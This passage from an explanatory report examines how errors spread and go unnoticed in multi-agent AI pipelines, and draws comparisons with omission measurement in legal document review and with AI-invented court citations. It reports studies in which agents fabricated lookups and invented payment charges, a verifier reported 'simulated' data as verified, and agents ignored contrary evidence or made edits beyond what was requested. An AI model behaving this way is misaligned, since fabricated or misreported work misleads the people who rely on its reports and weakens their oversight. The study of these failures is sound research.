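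Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that an error which slips past one gate has a fresh chance of being caught at the next. The data contradict this. The first gate flagged 75.4% of the errors and all three together flagged 76.9%, so 23.1% got past every gate, more than double the 10.6% that the model predicts. The same program with the same reference values tends to miss the same figures, for instance when one text has "$71.2B" and another has 71,200. (Measured survival was lower, at 16.2%, presumably because some unflagged figures dropped out during rewriting.)

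Checking early is still good advice, since the first gate provided nearly all the benefit. The case against a late checkpoint is weaker because it applies to running the same program a third time, not to using a different kind of reviewer.

### Why the check at the end changed almost nothing

To compare early and late checking, Singh and Pawar ran three versions of the pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model.

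| | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figures still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of false figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Score for internal consistency (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Checking at the end therefore cut survival by only 2.3 points, and Singh and Pawar conclude that when a pipeline verifies matters more than whether it does. The experiment can't support this conclusion for human review, because the final verifier was the matching program, which couldn't change the report. It had reference values taken from the source documents, which are even better for checking than the documents themselves. But a false figure "survives" if it is still in the text, so a check that can't change the text can't lower survival, however many errors it finds. The 2.3 points amount to eight figures out of 346, a difference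 that two runs of the same pipeline could easily produce by chance.

A manager who finds a false figure can send the report back, so what matters to them is how many errors a final check can find. In the first experiment, the matching program found 67.1% of all planted figures in the finished text, which is well below the 91.9% it found in the Researcher's output but still useful.

A person with the filings could do better than the program because they can undo a calculation and the program can't. If the report prints Boeing's cost as $71.2 billion, they can check that number directly against the filing. If it prints only an 8.3% rise, they need two years' figures and a division. If it mentions only "significant cost headwinds", they have no number to compare and have to judge whether the filings justify the phrase. Rewriting therefore creates extra work for a person with the filings too,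 but the 58.4% figure doesn't apply to them. For a manager who has only the report, GPT-4o's 50.9% is the nearer comparison, though a rough one because the false alarm rate is missing and the model is old.

The consistency scores are a warning for that manager, because the automatic rating, made without reference figures, was higher for a set of reports in which 80% had a false figure than for a set in which 31% did. The gates raised only one false alarm in 266 interventions, but in 87 cases the next agent removed the false value without adding the right one, leaving a gap that is easier for a reader to notice than a wrong number. The size of the rating difference is uncertain, though, because the first two columns come from effectively the same pipeline and still differ by 0.28 points.

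### When the doubt doesn't cross the handoff

The planted figures were false from the start, but perhaps more often an agent is unsure and has to choose. Suppose Norvane's extraction agent can't tell whether a line in the balance sheet already includes the loans due this year. It writes 320 in the table's only cell for debt. An agent that was certain of 320 would have written the same thing, so the table doesn't show that this one was unsure.

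*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that most interfaces between agents work like this cell. A search tool needs one query and a form needs one value per field, so an agent that was unsure between several options passes on only the one it picked. The paper calls this an *uncertain decision handoff*. It can lead to *confidence laundering*, in which the next agent treats a well-formed value as reliable and builds on it. This can happen even when the first agent is honest and careful, because the format has no place to record its uncertainty.

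The next agent can still doubt the figure itself, for example if it notices that 320 is low for the industry. Shi and colleagues distinguish this from receiving the original doubt. The next agent has to guess where the weakness lies, while the first agent knew that its doubt was about loans due this year. A confidence score alone has a similar defect. If the 320 came with a score of 60%, the analysis agent would know to be careful, but not whether to check the year, the currency or the definition of debt.

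As a remedy, Shi and colleagues propose passing along part of the model's internal state. In a small test, they had Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, answer each question from the HotpotQA benchmark several times and measured its uncertainty by the spread of its answers. Signals from inside the model predicted that uncertainty better than the answer alone, a confidence score or a written statement of doubt. In another comparison across several models, adding some kind of uncertainty signal made the receiving model less overconfident. These results are thin support for a claim about large pipelines, and the remedy wouldn't help a manager directly, since people can't read internal states. Shi and colleagues suggest adding a readable summary when a person has to inspect the work.

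People at the end of the pipeline depend on these interfaces too. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an office assistant whose user asks whether a contractor can have an exception to the rules on buying laptops. The assistant finds passages about employees but hardly anything about contractors, and it records that its search had poor coverage. The program uses this record to decide whether to search again. If it doesn't also show the record to the user, the answer will look as well founded as any other.

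Xia and colleagues rightly conclude that human governance can't restore a signal that the system lost at an earlier interface, but the user could still notice the gap by reading the policy themselves. A signal can also reach the user with a changed meaning. If the assistant printed "high confidence" because it had found many relevant passages, a user would probably think the label meant confidence in the answer.

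A doubt is often mentioned only once, so a single omission can remove it from every later step. If a summarising agent drops it, as some did in *Silence Is Endorsement*, a later writing agent gets no sign that caution is needed.

### Twenty edits to the same document

In some pipelines, each step edits the same document. An agent might reorganise Norvane's accounts by region, convert them to euros and later put them back in date order. Each edit can damage parts of the document unrelated to the instruction.

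*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces DELEGATE-52, a benchmark for measuring this damage. It has 310 working environments in 52 fields, from accounting to crystallography and music notation. Each contains a real document, five to ten possible edits and some related files that the edits don't need. Each edit is paired with another that undoes it. In one pair, the model splits a non-profit organisation's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them into one file in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, it ends up with the original ledger, so the researchers can measure errors by comparing the result with the original instead of writing a correct answer for every edit.

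The main test chained ten such round trips, for 20 interactions. After each round trip, a program written for the field broke the document into its parts and compared them with the original. For a recipe, ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score and tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, but rewriting it as 0.2 kilograms doesn't.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
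|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

On average, the weighted score fell by about 25% for the three best models and by about 50% across all 19. A 25% drop doesn't mean that a quarter of the sentences were wrong. Losses varied greatly by field. Seventeen models handled Python code without loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro kept at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields. Edits that reorganised the whole document, such as splitting and merging, did more damage than local ones.

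In individual runs, models often completed a round trip almost perfectly and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in the next. These large drops accounted for about 80% of the total loss, even though the averages decline gradually. At least one occurred in 55% of runs for GPT 5.4 and 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A manager who finds no errors in the first few versions of a document has therefore learned little about the later ones.

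Better models also made errors that are harder to see. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly altered it. A reader may notice that a month is missing from a ledger, but a wrong amount in March looks like any other amount. Comparing two versions doesn't easily solve this either. The general-purpose similarity measures that Laban and colleagues tried, including GPT 5.4 as a judge, explained at most a quarter of the variation in the scores from the field-specific programs. No person reviewed the documents, so the benchmark measures how much damage there is to find, not how much of it people would find.

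The design is also harsher than much real work. Users seldom ask for an edit and then ask to undo it, and the models received each instruction in a fresh session with no check in between. Four GPT models did 6 points worse on average when given basic tools for reading files and running code, but this was a simple set-up. Microsoft's follow-up to the paper, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, calls the benchmark a stress test and puts the loss at 19 to 34% for strong models and under 1% for Python. It also says that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools. This is plausible, but Microsoft sells such systems and gives no figure for the reduction.

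The newest models in these results date from early 2026. GPT 5.4 came out 16 months after the version of GPT 4o in the test and scored 57 points more, so today's models probably do better than the 25% suggests. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) tested 12 models on 200 tasks that required only deleting code, and found that Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 79.0% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol in 74.0%. Most models failed by leaving in code they should have deleted, but GPT-5.6 Sol usually removed the target and then deleted too much or changed something elsewhere. A reviewer who checks only the requested change would miss those extra deletions and changes. Each task was a single edit graded pass or fail, so the percentages can't be compared with the DELEGATE-52 scores, but they show that newer models still make careless edits, even in code.

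### Contrary evidence inside failed runs

Planted errors and reversible edits are artificial. Wang and colleagues studied 95 runs in which multi-agent systems failed without any interference. Most were attempts to answer questions using web searches, files and code. Claude, Anthropic's language model, read each run's record and filled in a form about where the error entered, what happened to it and whether anything contradicted it.

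In the 88 runs where its position could be calculated, the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through, or around step 9 of a 50-step run. The visible failure came a median of another 67% of the run later, which leaves later agents a long time to build on the mistake. Wrong decisions made with adequate information were the largest group of faults (42%), followed by fabrications (26%), such as a lookup that an agent reported but never performed.

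In ten runs, the managing agent gave its team a garbled or different task, so the team never saw the real question. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) compared single agents with agents that had the same tools but handed the work to others. Delegation lowered accuracy in most cases, by as much as 54 percentage points on questions about economic output after the models' training data ended, though one model, Qwen, often became more accurate.

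In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on it. Agents never mentioned it in 41 of these runs, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Replanning didn't help much. Agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had led to it, and none of the responses that Wang and colleagues recorded fully removed the error.

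The 88% shows that, in these failed runs, the final answer often left out information that would have warned its reader. It doesn't show how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general, because the sample excludes any run in which an agent noticed the evidence and rescued the task.

Relying on Claude for the annotations is another reason for caution. Claude had the information that the runs had failed, which makes contrary evidence easier to recognise, and nobody has yet compared its annotations with a human's on the same form. People had earlier marked the decisive mistake in the 88 runs, which allows an indirect check. Claude's starting point was within one step of theirs in 59% of the runs. Where the two differed, Claude's was usually earlier. This is expected, because its task was to find the first deviation, while theirs was to find the step whose correction would have saved the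 run.

A text search of the full collection, which didn't depend on Claude, showed that 26 of 58 runs by a system called Magentic-One ended when the model provider's content filter blocked a request. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had given. The people who labelled the runs blamed an agent other than the coordinating one for 21 of the 25. Someone who receives only the answer is even less likely than they were to know that no agent had reached it.

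### Sending the work back

If a manager notices that something is wrong, the obvious response is to send the report back to the agents. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can then find the cause. They collected 619 failed runs by six models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on long computer tasks that often involved several applications. Ten graduate researchers traced each failure to its root cause. Over four-fifths of the causes were misperceiving something, planning badly or stopping too soon, which trigger no error message. These mistakes went unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, and 60% came to light only at the final step.

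In one run, an agent auditing subscriptions skipped seven real payment records at step 14 and made up the charges. It saved the invented charges in a memo and, 50 steps later, put them in a draft post. Correcting only the post would have left the memo wrong.

The researchers restored each failed run to a point up to 25 steps after the mistake and let the same model continue. GPT 5.5 completes 85% of these tasks from a clean start, but it noticed a problem unprompted in only 38% of its 69 restored runs and recovered in 22%. Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well. At 25 steps after the mistake, the screenshot showing it was no longer among the 20 that the agents could see, and no model recovered without help. When a task involved several applications, agents mostly repaired what was on the screen, and in 67% of attempts they never returned to the application where the mistake had happened.

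Telling an agent that an error existed produced only about a third of the recoveries that hints could achieve. Telling it where the error was worked much better, although GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 still failed more than half the time. If a manager returns the Norvane report and comments that the ratio looks wrong, the agent may therefore change the ratio but leave the faulty debt table as it is. To say where the error is, the manager would have to trace it back to the extraction step, which the six pages don't record.

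## What litigation document review shows about omissions

An omission leaves the manager no sentence to check, so reading the report can't show how often omissions occur. Researchers have measured omissions in American litigation since the 1980s, because lawyers there have to search huge document collections on behalf of an opponent who has no access to them.

### From collection to production

In the *discovery* stage of a US lawsuit, each side can demand documents that bear on the dispute. The side that receives a demand first collects files from the employees likely to have relevant ones. It then removes duplicates and often keeps only the documents that match a search query. Reviewers classify each remaining document as relevant or not, and hold back any that are privileged, such as letters to the company's own lawyers. The relevant, unprivileged documents go to the other side and are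 called the *production*.

Most documents are excluded before the final set is handed over. *Evaluation of Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard, Baron and colleagues, 2010) describes a case against tobacco companies in which the government searched 18 million White House emails. The queries picked out 200,000, which 25 people spent six months reading. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) describes the Justice Department's demand for documents when the telephone company Verizon bought its rival MCI. Verizon collected 2.3 million documents from 83 employees, and about 1.6 million remained after duplicates were removed. A team of 225 lawyers reviewed these in about four months at a cost of $13.6 million, and Verizon handed over 176,440.

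Precision and recall measure how well a document review worked. *Precision* is the share of selected documents that are relevant, and *recall* is the share of relevant documents that were selected. The recipient can estimate precision by reading the production and counting the irrelevant documents. They can't calculate recall from the production alone, because the total number of relevant documents includes ones they have never seen. Two productions could be identical even if one left out ten relevant documents and the other left out ten thousand.

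The recipient does have some protection. Courts expect a reasonable search, though not a perfect one, and Oard and colleagues explain that a party can challenge a search if the produced documents suggest that others are missing, for example if an email answers a message nobody produced. A judge may tell the jury that it can assume the missing information was unfavourable to the side that failed to produce it. The producing lawyers therefore have good reason to care about recall, but they can still misjudge it badly even with access to the whole collection.

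### Lawyers who thought they had 75%

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested an IBM search program called STAIRS on just under 40,000 documents from a large corporate lawsuit. The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, which two paralegals turned into queries. The lawyers read the documents that came back and graded them as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant. They had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents, and they asked for more searches on each request until they stated in writing that they believed they had that many.

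Blair and Maron measured 40 of the requests. Average precision was 79% and average recall was 20%. Only one request reached 75% recall. The lawyers had wanted every vital document, but Blair (1986), in *Full Text Retrieval*, estimated average recall for vital documents at 48%, give or take 15 points. That figure leaves out 13 requests for which nobody found a vital document. If each of those requests had at least one that everyone missed, the average falls to 33%.

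The main problem was that relevant documents often used different words from the queries. In one request, the queries used the word "accident", but people who might have been to blame called it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty", and some documents discussed the technical cause without mentioning the accident. Another query used the phrase "trap correction". The researchers found the same device under the names "wire warp", "shunt correction system", "Roman circle method" and "air truck". They stopped after a 40-hour week of searching only because they had run out of time.

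Broad queries returned too many documents to read, so the searchers narrowed them by requiring several words, which lowers recall quickly. In one of Blair and Maron's examples, a searcher thinks of a word with probability 0.6, and a relevant document contains it with probability 0.7. For a second word, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6. If all four events are independent, a query that requires both words finds a given relevant document with probability 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.126.

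### Counting documents that nobody found

To estimate recall, Blair and Maron needed to know how many relevant documents the searches had missed. As a control, they drew a random sample from the documents that a search didn't retrieve and found no relevant ones. In *STAIRS Redux*, Blair (1996) explains that a typical request had only 100 to 200 relevant documents in the whole collection. If a search missed 120 relevant documents out of 40,000, or 0.3%, a random sample of 200 would contain none of them more than half the time.

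The researchers therefore looked where missed documents were likely to be. If the lawyers had accepted the results of a query that required the terms A, B, C and D, the researchers collected the documents that contained A, B and C but not D, then those with A, B and D but not C, and so on. They also widened the sets with synonyms. They then gave random samples from these sets to the lawyers, who graded them without knowing that they weren't ordinary search results.

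The method did not count relevant documents outside the near-miss sets, so true recall was 20% or lower, apart from sampling error. The same lawyers judged both the retrieved documents and the missed ones. When Blair sent them the same documents again weeks later, they sometimes moved one from vital to relevant, but never from relevant to irrelevant or the reverse. So the missing 80% were documents that the lawyers wanted once they saw them.

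The lawyers' failure to notice is more surprising because they and the paralegals had chosen the 40,000 documents themselves, from a larger set, over the course of a year. They remembered the gist of what they had read but not the wording, and a full-text search depends on the wording. Blair also tested whether they had mistaken precision for recall, but this doesn't seem to be the explanation, since they sometimes asked for more searching when everything retrieved so far was relevant. Blair's later paper favours what the information scientist Don Swanson called the "fallacy of abundance", in which finding plenty of useful material gives the impression that little is left.

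### Salton's objections

Salton (1986) argued in *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems* that STAIRS had performed normally, and even well. Searchers can usually raise recall by broadening a query, but they also get more irrelevant results. With narrow queries, Medlars, a medical database with over 700,000 documents, reached 19% recall at 80% precision, almost exactly the same as STAIRS. With broad queries, it reached 89% recall at 20% precision, but users had to read 500 to 600 documents per search. Salton saw no reason why lawyers who needed high recall couldn't use broad queries too.

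Salton also objected that Blair and Maron recommended indexing by hand without testing it. In a test on 44,000 aerospace records, searching the words of titles and abstracts had found 78% of the relevant records, while index terms assigned by experts had found 56%.

Blair and Maron (1990) replied point by point in *Full-text information retrieval*, and Blair gave several answers in his own papers. He argues that the recall figures for Medlars are too high because its evaluators used biased methods to estimate what they had missed. An evaluator who searches carelessly for missed documents will always report good recall. He also argues that broader queries weren't practical on STAIRS, where a single word could retrieve over 10,000 documents. Blair concedes that he and Maron didn't compare full-text search with indexing, and says they judged full-text search harshly partly because it then cost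 $26 to type in and check each document.

Salton was right about indexing, since the study had no evidence on it. But that dispute is about which search method is best, while a reviewer has to judge how much the search missed. If 20% recall is normal for a high-precision search, the lawyers should have expected something close to it, yet they believed they had found 75%. Salton gave no reason to think they could have detected the shortfall from the documents they had. The 20% figure doesn't predict recall for AI agents, though, because the study covered only two lawyers and one lawsuit, and current search tools that match meaning as well as words would probably find the "unfortunate situation" documents.

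### Elusion

Lawyers now have a name for the quantity that Blair and Maron had to estimate. *Elusion* is the share of discarded documents that are relevant. To measure it, reviewers draw a random sample from the discards and read it. Recall then follows:

Recall = relevant documents produced / (relevant documents produced + elusion × number of discards)

Suppose a company produces 10,000 documents at 80% precision, so 8,000 are relevant. Its reviewers rejected another 90,000. A sample of 1,500 rejected documents contains 30 relevant ones. That is an elusion of 2%, which implies that the reviewers missed 1,800 relevant documents. Recall is therefore 8,000 / 9,800, or about 82%.

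But the reviewers received only 100,000 documents, after a search query had removed 400,000 others. If 1% of those were relevant, the company missed another 4,000 relevant documents.

| | Documents | Share relevant | Relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced | 10,000 | 80% | 8,000 |
| Rejected by reviewers | 90,000 | 2% | 1,800 |
| Culled before review | 400,000 | 1% | 4,000 |

Recall for the whole process is 8,000 / 13,800, or about 58%. The sample from the rejected documents was sound, and 82% is a correct estimate for the review stage, but it does not measure what the cull removed. A lawyer who reports 82% as the recall of the production overstates it by 24 points.

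A low elusion rate can also be misleading. In the table, only 1% of the culled documents were wrongly culled, but that 1% equals half the number of relevant documents the company produced. The STAIRS searches are a more extreme case. A request with 150 relevant documents and 20% recall misses 120 of them, but elusion is only 0.3% because those 120 are among nearly 40,000 documents left behind.

Sampling error makes matters worse for large piles. With 30 relevant documents in a sample of 1,500, a 95% confidence interval for elusion runs from about 1.4% to 2.8%, which means between 1,260 and 2,520 missed documents and recall at the review stage between 76% and 86%. If a sample of the same size from the culled pile contains 15 relevant documents, the interval is narrower, at about 0.6% to 1.6%, but because the pile is so large, this means about 2,430 to 6,570 missed documents. Recall for the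 whole process could then be anywhere from 49% to 65%, even if the figure of 1,800 for the rejected documents is exactly right. Even if a sample of 1,500 from the culled pile contained no relevant documents, the pile could still contain 800.

The lawyers therefore need a sample from every pile that the process discarded, or one from the original collection before anyone removed anything. They should put most of their effort where most of the uncertainty is. With these figures, if they have time to read 3,000 discarded documents in total, about three-quarters should come from the cull. In the tobacco case, the queries excluded 17.8 million emails. If one in a thousand was relevant, the government missed 17,800, and it could not have discovered this by checking the 200,000 it reviewed.

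All of this assumes that the reader judges the sample correctly. When relevant documents are rare, even small mistakes matter. A reader who wrongly marks 1% of irrelevant documents as relevant would report an elusion of 1% for a pile that contains nothing relevant.

### Reviewers who disagree

Judging relevance is much less reliable than that. About two years after the Verizon review, Roitblat and colleagues had two teams of five experienced reviewers judge 5,000 of the documents again, without access to the original decisions. Oot, a senior Verizon litigator and one of the study's three authors, settled disagreements between the teams.

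| | Documents called relevant | Also called relevant in the original review |
|---|---|---|
| Original review | 488 | |
| Team A | 1,209 | 238 |
| Team B | 1,438 | 263 |
| Both teams, after Oot's decisions | 955 | 216 |

If Oot's version is correct, the original review had a recall of 23% (216 / 955) and a precision of 44%. If the original review is correct, the second review found only 44% of the relevant documents, with a precision of 23%. The data are not enough to determine which is right.

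Some of the gap probably comes from how strict each group was. OrcaTec (2011), the company where Roitblat worked, explains that reviewers differ both in how well they recognise evidence of relevance and in how much evidence they require. The two new teams marked two and a half to three times as many documents relevant as the original lawyers had, so they required less evidence.

Legal researchers usually measure agreement between two reviewers by *overlap*, which is the number of documents both call relevant divided by the number at least one calls relevant. If two reviewers each pick 100 documents and have 50 in common, the overlap is 50 / 150, or 0.33.

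| Who judged the documents | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Original Verizon review and Team A | 0.163 |
| Original Verizon review and Team B | 0.158 |
| Team A and Team B | 0.281 |
| Retired analysts, two pairs | 0.295 and 0.350 |
| Assessors in a 1990s search test, three pairs | 0.421 to 0.494 |
| One state archivist, judging the same documents twice | 0.602 to 0.806 |

The figures for the retired analysts come from *Alternative Assessor Disagreement and Retrieval Depth* (Webber, Chandar and Carterette, 2012). *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) cites them beside the archivist's. The search test was part of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running evaluation series sponsored by the US standards agency. Ellen Voorhees analysed the test and concluded that search systems had a practical limit of about 65% recall at 65% precision,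 because assessors disagreed so much that a search one judged perfect would get roughly that score from another.

The rows cover different documents and questions, so small differences between them mean little. The table does suggest that people agree with themselves considerably more than with each other, as Blair's lawyers did. More careful reading alone is therefore unlikely to remove the disagreement, because part of it is about what the request covers. Barnett and Godjevac (2011) compared seven groups of reviewers on the same documents and found none whose assessment was clearly superior, so there is no obvious best reviewer to follow.

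### People against software

If people are this inconsistent, software might do the job as well as they do. Roitblat and colleagues had two commercial systems classify the Verizon documents. The systems agreed with the original review on 83% and 84% of them, compared with 76% and 72% for the two human teams. Detection advantage is a fairer measure than agreement, because a program that rejected every document would have agreed with the original review more than 90% of the time. With the original decisions as the standard, the systems are still ahead, with detection advantages of 33 and 40 points compared with 27 and 28 for the teams. However, one of the systems had drawn on the teams' judgments, so it was not fully independent of them.

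Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, made a stronger claim about *technology-assisted review*, in which people judge a small part of the collection and software uses their decisions to classify the rest. They used data from a 2009 TREC exercise on 569,034 emails to compare two teams that worked this way with the exercise's human assessors, who were law students and lawyers from document-review companies. The teams' results ranged from 69% recall at 88% precision to 87% recall at 67% precision, which was better than the assessors would have achieved by reading every document.

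The last part is an estimate, since the assessors read only samples. There are other reasons for caution. One of the two teams came from the University of Waterloo, where Cormack works, and both researchers helped to coordinate the TREC legal exercises. In the previous year's round, according to Roitblat and colleagues, each team could spend up to ten hours with a senior lawyer who decided what was relevant, and could appeal to that lawyer against an assessor's decision. The lawyer upheld about 80% of the appeals. If the 2009 round followed the same rules, some of the teams' lead may have come from this help in learning the lawyer's view, and not from the software. Results from two teams also can't show that technology-assisted review is better in general, although the title claims only that it "can be".

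The study is still evidence that reading every document does not guarantee a complete production. Its assessors would have missed relevant documents that were in front of them, whereas the lawyers in the STAIRS study reliably recognised relevant documents but never received most of them.

### The Redgrave comparison

The latest dispute concerns generative AI. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two products from the software company Relativity on 45,004 documents from an archive about the opioid industry. One, aiR, uses a language model to label each document according to written instructions. The other is an older machine-learning tool that puts the documents most likely to be relevant first for a team of reviewers, 24 people according to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*. An expert judged a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant. Measured against the expert's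 judgments, aiR had 87.7% recall and 28.6% precision, while the older tool with its reviewers had 64.4% recall and 39.2% precision.

Cormack and Grossman reanalysed the data and argue that the two recall figures describe different processes. In the second process, a document had to satisfy both the software and a junior contract lawyer. The aiR figure includes everything that the software selected, with no lawyer to reject any of it. They calculated recall for both tools both ways:

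| | Contract lawyers make the final decision | Software makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| aiR | 59.5% | 88% |
| Older tool | 64% | 97.2% |

Within each column, the older tool has slightly higher recall. The headlines compared the 88% in the first row with the 64% in the second.

The contract lawyers account for most of the difference between the columns. They rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, so any process that gave them the final decision was limited to about 66% recall, however good the software was. The expert rejected 61% of the documents that the lawyers considered relevant. The overlap between the lawyers' and the expert's selections was 0.322, which is ordinary for this kind of work.

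Cormack and Grossman's second column is less favourable to the older tool than it appears. Without the reviewers, that tool would reach 97.2% recall by producing all 34,409 documents it had passed to them, about three-quarters of the 45,004 in the collection. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that producing so much would probably be disproportionate. The precision of aiR implies that it selected between a fifth and a quarter of the collection. With a stricter setting, aiR also agreed with the expert better than the contract lawyers did, with an overlap of 0.421. Cormack and Grossman developed the methods that come out best overall in the reanalysis. The expert's sample contained only 73 relevant documents, so the margins are wide, at 52 to 75% for the older process and 78 to 94% for aiR.

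None of these figures cover an earlier filter. The 45,004 documents were a small, non-random part of a collection of 1.4 million, so every recall figure in the dispute, like the 82% in the elusion example, is correct at best for one stage.

### What counts as an error

The contract lawyers rejected about 25 of the expert's 73 documents. They may have overlooked some, and read others carefully but understood the rule differently. The rule was subtle. Robert Keeling of Redgrave writes on Conventus Law that a document had to contain evidence about compliance with federal obligations, and that mentioning opioids or sales activity wasn't enough. Both kinds of rejected document can be called "missed", but only overlooking a document is a mistake in the ordinary sense.

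A second look can help separate slips from disagreements about the rule. If a reviewer sees a rejected document again and agrees that it belongs in the production, the rejection was a slip. If the reviewer stands by the rejection, the disagreement is about the rule, and someone with authority has to decide. The successful TREC appeals suggest that many first decisions would be reversed on a second look, though the teams presumably appealed where they expected to win. The STAIRS study meets this test best, because the people who accepted the missed documents had also asked for them.

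An error rate in this field therefore always depends on who is judging, but that doesn't make it arbitrary. The producing company's senior lawyer has to answer for the production in court, so leaving out a document that this lawyer would have included is a real omission, even if another competent lawyer would have left it out. At the lending firm, the equivalent judge is the manager who asked for the report. If the manager would have wanted to know about a pending lawsuit over a Norvane warehouse, leaving it out is an omission, even though an outside expert might consider it too minor to mention.

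A recall of 100% is also the wrong target when one person reviews the documents and another scores the review. A reviewer who scores 65% against an expert may have missed about a third of the relevant documents, or may have found them all but used a different standard of relevance. We can still compare two reviewers against the same expert if both were attempting the same task, a condition the Redgrave headlines did not account for.

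### How far this carries over to agents

The filtering steps of a pipeline closely resemble discovery. Norvane's retrieval agent searched only some databases, found 152 hits with its search terms, and kept 12. The manager is like the party that receives documents in discovery. If they have the 12 documents at all, they can judge whether those are relevant, but nothing in the folder shows what the agent left out. Twelve good documents may even reassure the manager, as good search results reassured the lawyers.

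Losses from successive filters also compound. Suppose the search finds 80% of the relevant documents, the selection keeps 80% of those, and the extraction agent opens 80% of what it receives. Each step would seem acceptable if tested alone, but together they keep only 51% of the relevant documents.

Elusion sampling works for the 140 rejected hits if the pipeline saved the list, and there are few enough that a person could read them all. It doesn't work for documents the search never hit, because the open web has no list of discards to sample from. Blair and Maron's near-miss method works better for those. A reviewer can drop one search term at a time, or replace it with a synonym, and see whether this turns up relevant documents the agent missed. Like the original method, this can prove that recall was low but not that it was high.

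The lending firm is better off than a litigant in two respects. First, it runs the pipeline itself, so nobody has an interest in withholding the discarded material. Second, a report usually needs each fact only once. If nine documents mention that a customer is leaving, an agent that finds only one of them has very low document recall but has missed nothing that matters. Lawyers often need all nine, because each may show who knew what and when. Low document recall is most dangerous for a report when a fact appears in only one place, as with Norvane's corrected annual report.

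Discovery has no counterpart to the rewriting steps. A produced email contains the words its author wrote, so a relevant document either reaches the other side or doesn't. An agent pipeline can retrieve a document and still drop an important fact from it. Norvane's balance sheet was in the folder, so a check on retrieval would have counted it as found, but the $40 million due within the year never reached the table. The recall figures from legal review don't include such losses, so they can't be used to estimate how much a written report omits. To measure those losses, an auditor would have to sample facts instead of documents, for example by picking random passages from the 12 sources, asking the manager which ones they would have wanted to know about, and looking for those in the six pages.

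## How often people miss errors that are on the page

Reviewers can find some errors using documents they already have. For example, the manager can find Norvane's missing $40 million by opening the balance sheet. Legal document review provides little evidence about these errors, because a litigant can't look up what the other side left out. Better evidence comes from court filings that cite invented cases, and from experiments in which people judged answers that the researchers already knew were right or wrong.

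### A brief that nobody checked

A citation in a US court filing is among the easiest claims to check. It names a case and a page, which any lawyer with access to a legal database can look up within minutes.

In *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal., 2025), a federal insurance dispute, a lawyer at Ellis George, one of the plaintiff's two law firms, used AI tools to write an outline for a ten-page brief. The lawyer emailed it to the other firm, K&L Gates, without mentioning where its citations came from. The K&L Gates associate who drafted the brief verified the cases he added himself but assumed that Ellis George had checked the ones in the outline. Another K&L Gates lawyer commented on the draft's argument and presumed that somebody would check the citations before filing. Ellis George took responsibility for the final version, but nobody at either firm had checked the outline's research.

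The brief went to Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge serving as special master, an official the court appoints to handle part of a case. Wilner found the cited cases persuasive, or at least intriguing, and went to read them. He couldn't confirm two of them and emailed the lawyers, who sent a new version the same day. It omitted those two citations but still contained about half a dozen other errors. By Wilner's later count, about nine of the 27 citations in the original were wrong in some way, at least two of the cases did not exist, and several quotations were invented. The lawyers had corrected only what he pointed to, much as the agents in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* repaired what was on the screen.

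When Wilner demanded an explanation, both K&L Gates lawyers went through the brief citation by citation. Each produced a list of corrections, including a case that neither could find. They could have done the same check before filing. Wilner called the firms' conduct "tantamount to bad faith", struck the briefs and ordered the firms to pay $31,100. He accepted that K&L Gates hadn't known about the AI.

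A checked outline looks the same as an unchecked one, so each lawyer could reasonably believe that another had checked it. A manager at the end of a pipeline could make a similar assumption if one of the agents has the job title "reviewer".

Such cases have become common. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It held an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 2026 the total was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026). The problem extends beyond case law. For *Future Field Solutions v. Van Norstrand*, a Maryland case from January 2026, Charlotin lists one invented case, one invented exhibit or submission and four misrepresented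 ones, all from a lawyer. Some courts now explicitly require the missing check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a new state rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

These counts can't give a detection rate because they include only fabrications that someone noticed, and nobody knows how many others went unnoticed. Wilner wrote that he had nearly included the false cases in an order of his own.

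### What a partial check finds

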